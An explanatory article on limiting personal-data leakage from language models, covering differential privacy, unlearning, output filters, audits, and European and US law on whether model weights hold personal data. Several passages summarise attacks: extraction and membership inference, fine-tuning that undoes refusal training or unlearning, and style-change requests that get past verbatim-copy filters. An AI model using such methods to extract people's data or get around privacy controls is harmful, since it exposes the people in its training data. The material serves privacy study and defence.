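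If the company later adds salaries to the directory, Priya has a reason to keep asking about Tom's pay, and the disclosure rate measured on questions about birthdays no longer applies.

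## Controls that limit leaks whatever the model is asked

Once the directory contains salaries, the company needs a control that works however Priya words her question and however often she asks it. The control has to limit what training can store in the weights, which data go into training, or which documents software passes to the model, because it can't depend on how the model replies.

### Differential privacy

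Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of a process such as training. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues give the standard definition in *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide written mostly by Google researchers. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. Training involves chance, so a training process M can produce many different models from the same data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

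Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the record makes no difference. If ε is 2, adding or removing the record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, apart from the small allowance δ.

This is a guarantee because the definition covers every set S. S could be all the models that reveal Tom's salary in reply to one particular prompt, or all the models that are vulnerable to an attack nobody has invented yet. The definition also assumes an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset and has plenty of computing power.

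The allowance δ has to be tiny. A process that publishes each record in full with probability δ satisfies the definition even with ε = 0, yet with a million records and δ at one in a million, it exposes one person on average. Developers therefore usually set δ below one divided by the number of records.

The differential privacy guarantee also holds whatever people later do with the model, provided they don't go back to the original data. An attacker can send a million prompts, read the weights or fine-tune the model on other text without weakening the guarantee. Refusal training lacks this property, since a few small updates to the weights can undo it. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), a paper on summarizing sensitive text, notes that instructing a model not to reveal identities does not by itself establish differential privacy.

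### Capping, noise and accounting

In ordinary training, the software takes a batch of examples, calculates how each would change the model's weights, and applies the average change. The usual private version, called DP-SGD, modifies this in three ways.

Differentially private training caps each example's influence on the model. For each example, the software computes a gradient, a long list of numbers that describes how to change the model's weights. If the gradient's overall magnitude exceeds a limit C, the software scales it down to C. A strange or rare record therefore can't change the weights more than any other record can.

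Next, the software adds random noise proportional to C to the sum of the gradients. Since one record can shift the sum by at most C, the noise makes it hard to tell whether that record was included.

Finally, it keeps account of the total, because every step reveals a little more. Simply adding up the steps gives a valid but very pessimistic total. If each of k steps has the same ε, a better formula for the total is

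√(2k × ln(1/δ′)) × ε + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

where δ′ is a small addition to δ. For 10,000 steps with ε = 0.01 each, simple addition gives a total of 100. The formula gives about 6.3 when δ′ is one in a million, because the random leaks partly cancel out. Modern accounting software finds tighter totals still, partly by taking into account that each step uses only a random sample of the data.

Private training takes a lot of computation. The software has to calculate and cap a separate gradient for every example, and it needs very large batches to keep the noise small compared with what the examples have in common.

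### The limit on membership inference

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be the set of models that make the attacker answer "yes". If the record was in the data, the probability of landing in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

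At a false-positive rate of 1% and ε = 2, the attack can catch at most about 7.4% of members. At ε = 10, the same formula gives about 220, which sets no limit because a rate can't exceed 1. Applying the definition to the attacker's "no" answers gives a second limit, but at ε = 10 it only rules out true-positive rates above 99.996%.

The table also shows the effect on an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the data. Ignoring δ, no result can multiply the attacker's odds by more than e^ε.

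| ε | Most members an attack can catch at 1% false positives | Most certain that a 50% suspicion can become |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 98% |
| 10 | 99.996% | 99.995% |

Ponomareva and colleagues call values of ε below 10 reasonable and reserve "strong" for values below 1. They accept the higher values because the definition assumes an attacker who knows everything except one record, whereas real attackers know much less and usually learn far less than the limit allows. That may well be true, but at ε = 10 the formula guarantees almost nothing, so the reassurance comes from experience with known attacks.

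### VaultGemma

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, the 1-billion-parameter model was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where one record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 770 words. Google trained the model on the same 13-trillion-token dataset as Gemma 2 27B, in 100,000 steps that each drew on about 518,000 sequences.

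Google's *VaultGemma model card* describes a pretrained model that developers can tune for particular tasks. VaultGemma has not been trained to refuse requests the way most chatbots have, but it has a stated limit on leakage, which they lack.

Google ran the usual 50-token memorization test on about a million of the model's training passages and found no exact or near copies. Every earlier and later Gemma model in the comparison had memorized some text. A 50-token test is a poor way to detect memorized phone numbers, but this model's guarantee also covers short items like these.

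The cost in performance was large. The table gives scores on three standard tests, with GPT-2, a model from 2019, for comparison.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Gemma 3 also benefited from a newer training recipe, so privacy does not explain the whole gap. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) also compares VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, which learned from the same mix of data but is twice the size. Each model wrote encyclopedia articles, and another model checked the claims against Wikipedia. On 231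 science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.3% of Gemma 2's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training ended before the Wikipedia articles existed.

Models trained with differential privacy lose facts because the method lets them learn very little about anything that appears in only one record, whether it is a patient's diagnosis or the capital of a small country. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts to see how much repetition a private model needs. At ε = 30, the model learned a fact only if it appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13 and below, it learned none of them, even with that much repetition. GPT-2 is small and the experiment artificial, so these thresholds would not carry over to a large model. The private models in the study also made up false details in place of the facts they had failed to learn, which in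 a hospital could be worse than an omission.

Google's later work has concentrated on fine-tuning. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, June 2026) presented tools for protecting a company's own fine-tuning data and did not announce a larger pretrained model.

### One sequence and one person

VaultGemma's guarantee protects individual training sequences, but a person may appear in many of them. According to *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but it can generally provide a fact if many sequences contain relevant information.

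The guarantee weakens quickly as a person's details appear in more sequences. If they appear in k sequences, ε becomes kε. With VaultGemma's ε of 2, two sequences give 4 and five give 10, the bottom row of the table above. An email signature could easily appear five times. A single web page could too, because Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee. These totals are upper limits, so they don't show that VaultGemma leaks such details.

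Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* product page says that the model "helps ensure privacy compliance". However, the model's privacy guarantee is stated for pieces of text, not for the people to whom data protection law gives rights.

A developer can protect people more directly by treating everything from one user as a single record. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* describes doing this for summaries by combining all of a user's contributions and then capping the total, so the limit is the same whether the user had one conversation or 500. Sinha and McKenna agree that this is better wherever data can be matched to users, but most web text can't be matched this way.

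Even with good user records, it is hard to say whose data a text is. An email concerns its sender, its recipients and anyone it mentions, and several relatives may discuss the same person's illness from separate accounts. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that the protection weakens gradually as more users share a secret, so a secret known to five users still has some protection. The protected unit can also be larger than a single user, but private fine-tuning of a language model typically needs tens of thousands of units, which rules out treating each hospital as one record.

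*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) treats this as a sign of a deeper mismatch, because language has no universal unit of sensitive information. Protecting whole conversations can require so much noise that the output is useless, while if only single words are protected, the rest of the sentence can still reveal the secret. The objection is strongest for free-flowing text such as chats, but a clinic with one file per patient should use the file as its natural unit.

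### Private fine-tuning on a public base

Because private pre-training is so demanding, developers often take an ordinary model and apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune it. In image classification, this approach has produced much more accurate models. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) report in *Position* that a private classifier trained only on the ImageNet collection reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8, while one that first learned from 4 billion web images without privacy protection reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

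Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object to calling such models private, because the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data and doesn't protect people whose data was scraped from the web. Some of those people posted their contact details for one purpose, and others had their details posted by someone else. If one of them asks why a "private" model leaked their data, the only possible answer is that their data was not in the part considered worth protecting.

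They also doubt that private fine-tuning will do as well in practice as it does on tests where the public and private data resemble each other. Every category in one popular image test, for example, also appears in the public data the model was trained on first. Medical records may be much less like anything on the web. Their other concern is that the largest models run only on a company's servers, so people have to give the company their private data to use them.

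A hospital that fine-tunes a public model on its patients' files using differential privacy with a small ε limits what the model can reveal about each file, and may reasonably prefer this to ordinary fine-tuning. But it should say that the guarantee covers only those files, because the model may still reproduce a stranger's address from the web pages it was first trained on.

The same technique can protect the examples that shape a model's behavior. In *PSA*, Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025) steered models toward or away from seven behaviors, including refusal, by adding a fixed pattern to the models' activations. They calculated the pattern from example answers, capped each example's influence and added noise. An attacker can question the steered model indefinitely without learning more about the examples than the stated limit allows. The capping and the noise set that limit, so it would be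 the same whether the pattern made the model refuse more or less.

### Leaving data out and removing duplicates

A simpler control is to leave a record out of the training data. If the developer removes every copy before training starts, the model cannot memorize the record. Finding every copy is difficult because other documents may repeat its contents, as happened with Phi 4.

A model may also infer information that was not in its training data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a person whose records a developer has removed. The model has still learned from data about many similar people, so if a user enters some facts about that person, it may correctly infer their state of health. The paper also shows an image generator that was trained without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse but still produced a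 recognizable Mickey, because it had learned from people's own holiday photographs.

Differential privacy guarantees that the model will behave almost as it would have if it had been trained without a given record, so it also can't prevent anything that would have happened without that record.

Removing duplicates addresses the main cause of memorization. Results for the repeated research papers in the OLMo 2 experiment suggest that it also makes membership inference harder. Deduplication saves computing time, so developers have little reason not to do it. But it lowers the odds of memorization without putting an upper limit on them. Software that looks for exact duplicates will keep two letters that differ only in their dates, and a model can still memorize a few of the records that truly appear only once.

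### Access control

Access control gives the strongest assurance for documents that a model looks up. If nobody has trained the model on a document, and software keeps it out of the model's input whenever a certain user asks a question, the model's reply to that user can't depend on what the document says. In terms of differential privacy, ε and δ are both zero for that document. This protection takes engineering work, but it doesn't make the model lose facts. Access control is why Priya could not extract Tom's salary from the version of the pay system that retrieved only her own row.

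The system has to check the user's access before the text reaches the model. It has to base that check on the user's login, because a user can type "I am the head of human resources" into a chat.

Fine-tuning can undo access control. A company might restrict its personnel files to five people and then fine-tune its assistant on those files along with everything else. The model may have memorized the files, and its weights carry no permissions, so any employee who uses the assistant might be able to extract restricted information, even if the document store blocks them from opening the files. To prevent this, the company can keep restricted files out of fine-tuning or train a separate model on them that only those five people can use.

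Access control also enforces permissions that were set by mistake. It could not have stopped EchoLeak, because the victim was entitled to open the documents.

### Filters on copied text

A filter on the model's output can guarantee that, whatever the prompt, no reply contains more than a set number of consecutive words from a protected text. But people care about the information in the text, and the filter does not limit how much of that a reply reveals.

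In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2023), Ippolito and colleagues built an efficient filter that stopped every exact copy of training text, but the models still leaked the same material in slightly altered form. Asking for a change of style got around the filter, and sometimes the original prompts worked unchanged. Developers who tested for exact copies would have found none and might have concluded that the problem was solved.

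A filter with a looser matching rule catches more near-copies but also blocks more harmless text, and no setting will catch every paraphrase. For example, "Tom earns sixty thousand" shares no long string with the spreadsheet row that lists his salary. Short items cause false matches instead. A filter that blocked every four-digit number in a personnel file would also block many harmless uses of the same numbers.

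Filters also have drawbacks. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company may have to keep a copy of the information it wants to suppress so that the filter can recognize it. This is awkward if the person concerned asked the company to delete it. A visible block can also confirm that a text is on the protected list, much as a selective refusal can. Finally, a filter protects only the service it is attached to, so someone who has the weights can run the model without it.

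Filters remain useful against accidental copying, and they are cheap.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove something from a model after training. It appeals to companies that have been asked to delete a person's data and don't want to retrain their model. Bogen and colleagues argue that the word covers two different goals, removal and suppression, and that people often assume that achieving one achieves the other.

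Removing a record from a model means producing a model that the record has not influenced. The sure way is to delete the record from the dataset and retrain from scratch, which is usually too expensive for a large model. Some methods organize the training from the beginning so that less of it has to be repeated after a deletion. A company can't apply these to a model it has already trained in the ordinary way. Other methods adjust the trained model's weights and come with a proof that the result is close to a retrained model. Researchers developed nearly all of both kinds for simpler systems, such as image classifiers.

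Most unlearning of language models is suppression, in which the developer trains the model further to make it less likely to produce certain content. Bogen and colleagues say these methods more closely resemble alignment, the training that shapes a model's behavior, and arguably have nothing to do with unlearning. If so, they share the main weakness of refusal training, and attackers should be able to reverse them by fine-tuning.

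Deeb and Roger tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They applied existing unlearning methods to a set of facts, then fine-tuned the model on some of those facts and questioned it about the others. Nobody could guess the second group from the first, so correct answers had to come from information still in the weights. For facts learned in pre-training, fine-tuning recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. The email addresses that Li and colleagues recovered were similarly still in the weights, although training on unrelated text had hidden them as a side effect.

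The best evidence for unlearning comes from methods that rebuild the model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues first suppressed the unwanted knowledge in the usual way. They then damaged a copy of the model with random noise and trained it to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. The copy relearned the suppressed model's behavior but had no outputs from which to relearn the unwanted knowledge. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version resisted later fine-tuning as well as a model retrained from scratch on filtered data, using 60–80% as much compute.

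This is an advance because it suggests that a developer can remove knowledge without filtering the whole dataset and retraining from scratch. But it is far from the quick edit that "unlearning" suggests, and the tests concerned broad skills. A company would need evidence that the method can remove a single patient's letter before telling the patient that the letter was gone. Suppression is still useful when outsiders can only query the model, if the company describes it accurately.

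### Audits with planted records

A company can check a privacy claim by writing many fake records and adding a randomly chosen half to the training data. After training, testers run a membership attack on all the records. Random selection ensures that the two halves differ in no other systematic way.

Rearranging the earlier limit turns the results into an estimate:

ε ≥ ln[(true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate]

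Suppose the developer claims ε = 2 and plants 1,000 out of 2,000 records. If the attack flags 200 of the planted records and 10 of the others, the estimate is ln(20%/1%), or about 3.0. Allowing for chance in both rates lowers it to about 2.3, if results for different records are independent. That is still above 2, so the claim is false, perhaps because of a programming error in the capping or the noise. Audits are valuable because a correct proof does not help if the software doesn't do what the proof assumes. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes a software library that includes tools for both private training and auditing.

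If the attack flags only 40 of the planted records and 10 of the others, the estimate is about 1.4. This is consistent with ε = 2, with ε = 10, or with no guarantee at all, because an audit can only show that ε is at least a certain size. The attack on OLMo 2 identified 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, which gives an estimate of about 1.3. With that estimate, the model would have passed an audit for ε = 2, although the Allen Institute for AI had not used differential privacy.

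A better attack or different records might have produced a failing result. In the same experiment, when each kind of document had its own threshold, the attack caught about half of the Stack Exchange posts, which gives an estimate of almost 4. Du and colleagues warn that defenses supported only by experiments may fail against stronger attacks. Testers should therefore plant the kinds of record most likely to leak, such as short, formulaic and unusual ones, and report the worst results as well as the average.

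Audits can also test for risks that a guarantee doesn't cover. If the guarantee covers only single records, testers can plant the same invented patient in ten records and measure how much easier that patient is to detect than a patient in one record. In a document store, they can plant a file that a test account isn't allowed to open, then check whether the search passes any of it to the model.

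## When the law treats a model as holding personal data

Attack tests and audits also help decide how far European data protection law reaches. The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous information. European regulators agree that developers must follow the GDPR when they train on personal data, but have disagreed about whether the finished model contains personal data. If its weights do, every company that stores or runs the model needs a lawful basis for doing so, and people can ask for their data to be erased from it. If the weights are anonymous, the GDPR applies only to the training set and to any personal data in what users type or what the system replies.

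In September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead European regulator for many large technology companies, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) to settle the question. The EDPB brings together the national data protection authorities, which then had no common position.

### The European test

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Some models clearly are not, such as one that a developer has fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to imitate that voice, or one built to answer questions about the people in its training data. For other models, authorities have to decide case by case, by considering two likelihoods:

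1. that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by methods that work only some of the time;
2. that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

The model is anonymous only if both likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person whose data the developer used. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Which means are reasonably likely depends on the cost and time involved, the technology available now and in the near future, and what else an attacker could find out. It also depends on who could get hold of the model, including people not meant to have it.

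The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant", but its test applies to every person, so a developer cannot rely on an average. Suppose a developer trained a model on the records of a million people, and a well-known attack always recovers the same one of those records and no others. The average risk is one in a million, but the risk to the person whose record is recovered is 100%, so the model is not anonymous.

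The opinion is guidance for authorities, not legislation, and a court could interpret the GDPR differently.

### Why a refusal rate does not settle the question

A refusal rate is evidence only about the likelihood of obtaining personal data by querying the model. The EDPB lists measures that affect a model's outputs among the things an authority should examine, but notes that they may not stop extraction by someone with direct access to the model. Refusal training is one of these measures. The authority has to consider direct access even if the company offers the public only a chat window, because weights can leak or be stolen.

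The EDPB tells authorities that when a model passes tests against well-known attacks, this is evidence only that it resists those attacks. A model's refusal of typed requests is therefore not evidence that it resists fine-tuning.

The table applies the two parts of the test to controls and evidence discussed in earlier sections.

| Evidence a company might offer | Extraction by someone with the weights | Disclosure in reply to queries |
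|---|---|---|
| High refusal rate | None | Some, for requests like those tested |
| Filter on the system's outputs | None | Some, while the filter is in place |
| Failed attacks by testers who had the weights | Some, for those attacks | Some, for similar attacks |
| Removal of duplicates before training | Some | Some |
| Differential privacy with a small ε | Strong, for each protected record | Strong, for each protected record |

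Successful extraction doesn't always settle the question either. In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a submission to a German government consultation, law professor Pesch (2025) points out that the legal test concerns likelihood and effort. A model might still count as anonymous if an expert could extract personal data from it only with enormous effort. But she considers it highly likely or even certain that people can identify someone from a publicly available general-purpose model. Researchers keep trying to extract personal data from such models and succeeding, and a chatbot user may only need to ask who someone is.

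Most extraction tests look for exact copies of training text, but the GDPR protects personal information in any wording. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the knowledge of facts as a weaker form of memorization and notes that the facts models store include personal data. If a model correctly gives a person's employer and illness in a new sentence, a test for 50-token exact copies would not detect it, but the model could still count as holding personal data under the GDPR.

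The EDPB accepts that authorities may reach different conclusions about a public model, which unknown people can attack by unknown methods, and a model that only a company's employees can use. A company that keeps its weights secure and limits who can query the model therefore has a better case that the model doesn't hold personal data than a company that publishes its weights.

The company has to make that case itself. The EDPB expects it to document its threat model, the measures it took during training, and who tested the model, how and with what results. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the company has not met its duty to demonstrate compliance. Pesch wants authorities to enforce this strictly, because outsiders rarely have the information to assess a model, while companies can run the studies themselves.

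### Hamburg's argument that weights hold no personal data

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg (HmbBfDI) took the opposite view. It argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data, so the GDPR does not regulate merely keeping one on a server. The GDPR would still apply to training on personal data and to the inputs and outputs of a chatbot built on the model.

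The authority's first reason was technical. A model receives the name Mia Müller as the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which refers to anyone, and its weights record only how tokens tend to follow one another. The authority contrasted this with what the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, each of which points to a particular person or to something that belongs to them. It also did not accept that weights are like an encrypted file, since no key restores all of the original text.

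This argument would also imply that a paper file on Mia Müller is not about her, since its letters do not individually refer to anyone either. The file is about her because of how the letters are arranged. If a model reliably continues her name with her address, the relationships between tokens carry that information in the same way. The EDPB similarly says that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection. Nobody can reconstruct a whole training set from a model, but Mia Müller's concern is with her own address.

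The second reason, about effort, is stronger. Under the Court of Justice's 2016 ruling in *Breyer*, a case about IP addresses, a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it or if it takes a disproportionate amount of time, money and labor. The Hamburg authority argued that extraction attacks might be excluded on both grounds. They require expertise, the attacker needs the training data to tell real text from invented text, and deliberately getting around a company's safeguards may be a crime in Germany. The authority discounted the $200 cost of the first attack on ChatGPT because it covered only the queries, not the researchers' time or the nine terabytes of text they used for checking.

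The EDPB cites the same paragraph of *Breyer* for its own test, so on this point the two bodies disagree mainly about facts, and those facts can change. Later attacks recovered much longer texts from newer chatbots, some for a few dollars. An attacker can also check a phone number by dialing it, without the training data. But those attacks recovered famous books, and finding an obscure person's record would still take much more effort, if the model has memorized it at all. The argument from effort may therefore hold for some models and some people, but it cannot show that language models in general hold no personal data.

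The Hamburg authority cited similar guidance from 2023, in which the Danish authority compared a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated conclusions. The Hamburg authority still advised companies running their own models to use the developer's safeguards and add others, such as filters, to prevent data extraction.

The Hamburg authority appears to have since changed its position. In May 2025, a consumer organization asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and the court heard from the head of the authority. Pesch reports in *AI hot mess* that, according to two people who were in the courtroom, he abandoned the view that language models are not personal data. One was working for the consumer organization and the other was an independent observer. The official minutes note that he made a statement but do not record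 what he said.

The court ruled for Meta the next day. Four days later, the authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (HmbBfDI, 2025) warned users that training data are "irrevocably incorporated" into AI models and that an objection can affect only future training. This fits the reported change of position but does not confirm it, because data can influence a model without being recoverable from it. Germany's federal authority, the BfDI (2025), was more direct when it opened the consultation to which Pesch responded, saying that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

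### The French method

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has turned the EDPB's test into a procedure. It finalized its recommendations in July 2025 and announced them in *AI* (2025). Its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) explains the method in English.

The developer first looks for warning signs. In the training data, these include names and addresses, rare records and duplicates. In the model, they include many parameters relative to the amount of data, fine-tuning on personal data, and a lack of differential privacy. A successful attack by researchers on a similar model is another warning sign. A developer that finds such signs will usually have to attack its own model, starting with the easiest methods. The CNIL stresses that a quick test can prove memorization, but that neither a quick test nor the absence of any one warning sign can rule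 it out.

One of its examples is a hospital that pre-trains a model on public text and fine-tunes it on medical reports from which it has removed the patients' names. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text but nothing from the reports. The hospital can stop testing if it assumes that simple queries could also extract the reports and protects the model accordingly. If it wants to treat the reports as safer than that, it has to try stronger attacks first, because the failure of simple queries doesn't prove that the reports are secure.

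The CNIL also gives output controls a legal role that the model-level test does not. A company might put a model that fails the test inside a system with limited access, filtered outputs and monitoring. Use of that system may fall outside the GDPR if nobody can reach the weights through it and the likelihood of extracting personal data by using it is insignificant. Refusal training could contribute to that result, but the company must always test the system against attacks, including those that only sometimes succeed. The model inside remains subject to the GDPR, so whoever supplies it still has duties.

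A developer may wrongly conclude that its model holds no personal data, or a new attack may overturn a conclusion that was correct when it was made. The CNIL says the developer must then consider whether the extraction of personal data is a data breach, which it would have to report within 72 hours if people are at risk. A developer that did a thorough analysis and could not have foreseen the attack is not necessarily at fault. But in serious cases, the CNIL may order it to retrain the model or withdraw it.

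*Language models with and without personal data*, an analysis by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a position between Hamburg's and the EDPB's. It treats the prompt as the key that identifies a person, and holds that whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that key depends on the application. The same weights could therefore hold personal data in a public chatbot but not in a tool that only corrects spelling. This matches how the risk varies in practice, but it means a person cannot get a single answer about whether a model contains their data.

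### Access and erasure

The practical stakes are clearest when someone uses the GDPR's right of access (Article 15) or right to erasure (Article 17).

| Situation | Hamburg authority, 2024 | EDPB and CNIL, if the model is not anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| A company stores the weights on its server | Outside the GDPR | Within the GDPR |
| Someone asks for access | Right covers inputs and outputs | Right also covers data in the model |
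| Someone asks for erasure | Right covers inputs and outputs | Right also covers the model, but has limits |
| The developer trained the model unlawfully | No effect on other companies' use of it | Other companies must check how the developer made it |

The last row matters to businesses that buy models. *Do LLMs actually store data?*, a comparison of the two positions by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, warns that such a check would take considerable effort. Under the EDPB's approach, a company can avoid the problem if the developer has made the model truly anonymous, because unlawful training should then not affect the model's later use.

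The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) explains how a developer should answer requests. Researchers cannot yet determine from the weights everything a model has memorized about one person, so the developer may say that it cannot identify the person in the model. It should then let the person supply more details, such as prompts that seem to make the model output their data. For generative models, the CNIL recommends that developers also have their own procedure to query the model about the person. If these searches find nothing but cannot rule out memorization, the developer should tell the person that the model may have memorized their data.

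Refusal training can make it harder to show that a model holds someone's personal data. A person who asks a chatbot about themselves and gets a refusal has no prompt to send to the developer as evidence. The developer would also get refusals if it searched using only ordinary questions, so a serious search would need methods that get past them.

The right to erasure also has limits. The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm disclosure could do against the cost of acting on the request. In one of its examples, a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model that correctly describes public figures' roles. The developer may in principle refuse, because retraining would cost too much. In another, an insurance model reveals the settlement of a claim from its training data. The developer must in principle offer the claimant a solution.

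The CNIL considers retraining without the data the most effective solution. A developer can handle many requests in one periodic retraining, but the GDPR normally allows one month for a reply, plus two more for complex cases. Until the model is retrained, or if retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL accepts filters on the system's outputs, provided the developer shows that people cannot get around them. It prefers general rules that detect and mask personal data over a list of people who have complained. Such a list would itself need protection, and the changes it makes to outputs could help an attacker work out who is on it.

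A person can establish that a model holds their data and still get only a filter as a remedy. The CNIL says that a filter leaves the data in the model. Training the model to refuse questions about that person would also leave the data there, and the CNIL considers controls in the surrounding system more robust than changes to the model itself.

Pesch also thinks that filters may be adequate in some cases, partly because removing one person's data from a model can make other people's data easier to extract. But she warns that models can undermine the right to have data erased from other sources. If a newspaper deletes an old article about someone's bankruptcy, or a search engine stops listing it, a model trained earlier may still be able to repeat the article's contents.

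### Regulation in 2026

The Irish DPC has since dealt mostly with what companies put into models. *Data Protection Commission publishes AI Insights Report* (2026), from September, describes the DPC's discussions with companies about some 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. Most of these discussions ended in recommendations, although the DPC says it also intervened urgently where companies had not dealt with risks. The full report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), groups its AI observations under headings such as transparency, legal basis, the right to object and data minimization. No heading covers whether models hold personal data.

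On December 4, the DPC (2026) announced that several technology companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages obtained through AI agents that users connect to their email and chat accounts. The DPC said such training does not comply with the GDPR, partly because the agents also read messages from people who know nothing about them. Several companies also promised not to train on special category data, such as health information, and discussions on that subject continue.

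These commitments protect people better than training the finished model to refuse, because they keep the messages out of the weights. But they cover only training, so an agent with access to someone's inbox can still disclose its contents while carrying out a task.

The Council of Europe, a 46-country organization separate from the EU, has been drafting guidelines on language models under its data protection treaty, Convention 108+. *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) covers a version dated August 26, which the treaty's committee planned to adopt at its November meeting. The guidelines would explain existing duties without creating new ones.

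Like the Hamburg authority, the draft distinguishes a language model from the system around it, but it uses the distinction to widen the inquiry. It says that a system may be processing personal data even if none appear in the user's request or the final reply, because the data may pass through a memory, a search or a connected tool. On this view, a refusal is not evidence that the system did not process personal data, since an assistant that retrieves Tom's salary and then declines to reveal it has already processed it.

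In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have narrowed the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information about a person would not have been personal data for an organization that had no means reasonably likely to be used to identify that person, even if another organization could identify them. A company running a purchased model could then have argued that the weights were anonymous in its hands because it had no realistic way to extract anyone's data.

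The member states did not accept that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on October 21. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) both report that the member states would keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymization, the practice of replacing names and other identifiers with codes.

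The member states want to make it easier to train AI on personal data. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), in the German outlet netzpolitik.org, describes their position as weakening data protection, and the campaign group noyb called it "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament before the position can become law. If it did, developers would find it easier to justify training on personal data, but the definition behind the EDPB's test would stay the same. More models might then lawfully hold personal data, and people's rights over those data would matter more.

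### US privacy law

In August 2024, Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* reported that Hamburg's paper had intensified an international debate over what happens to personal data inside language models. A month later, California took the opposite position from Hamburg in an amendment to its consumer privacy act. The amendment, Assembly Bill 1008, has applied since January 2025 and states that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

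The word "capable" suggests that a model that could output someone's data still counts even if it normally refuses to. But the amendment does not specify how much effort it may take to get the data out, which the European test is meant to address. The California act also excludes much publicly available information, and its right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request. Someone whose details a developer scraped from a public website may therefore gain little from the act.

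In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition and about deleting their photos. The settlement required the company to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, as well as the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The commission did not have to show that anyone could recover a photo from the models, because deletion was a remedy for how the company had obtained and kept the data. The same requirement would have applied to a model that never revealed any of that data.

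### Copyright rulings on model weights

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright cases. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Simple prompts had led ChatGPT to reproduce much of the lyrics. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular works and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. The court held that the models had memorized the lyrics, and that both the weights and the chatbot's replies contained unlawful copies. It reasoned that the weights counted as a copy even though the lyrics were spread across numerical values, because people could make the lyrics perceptible again by technical means.

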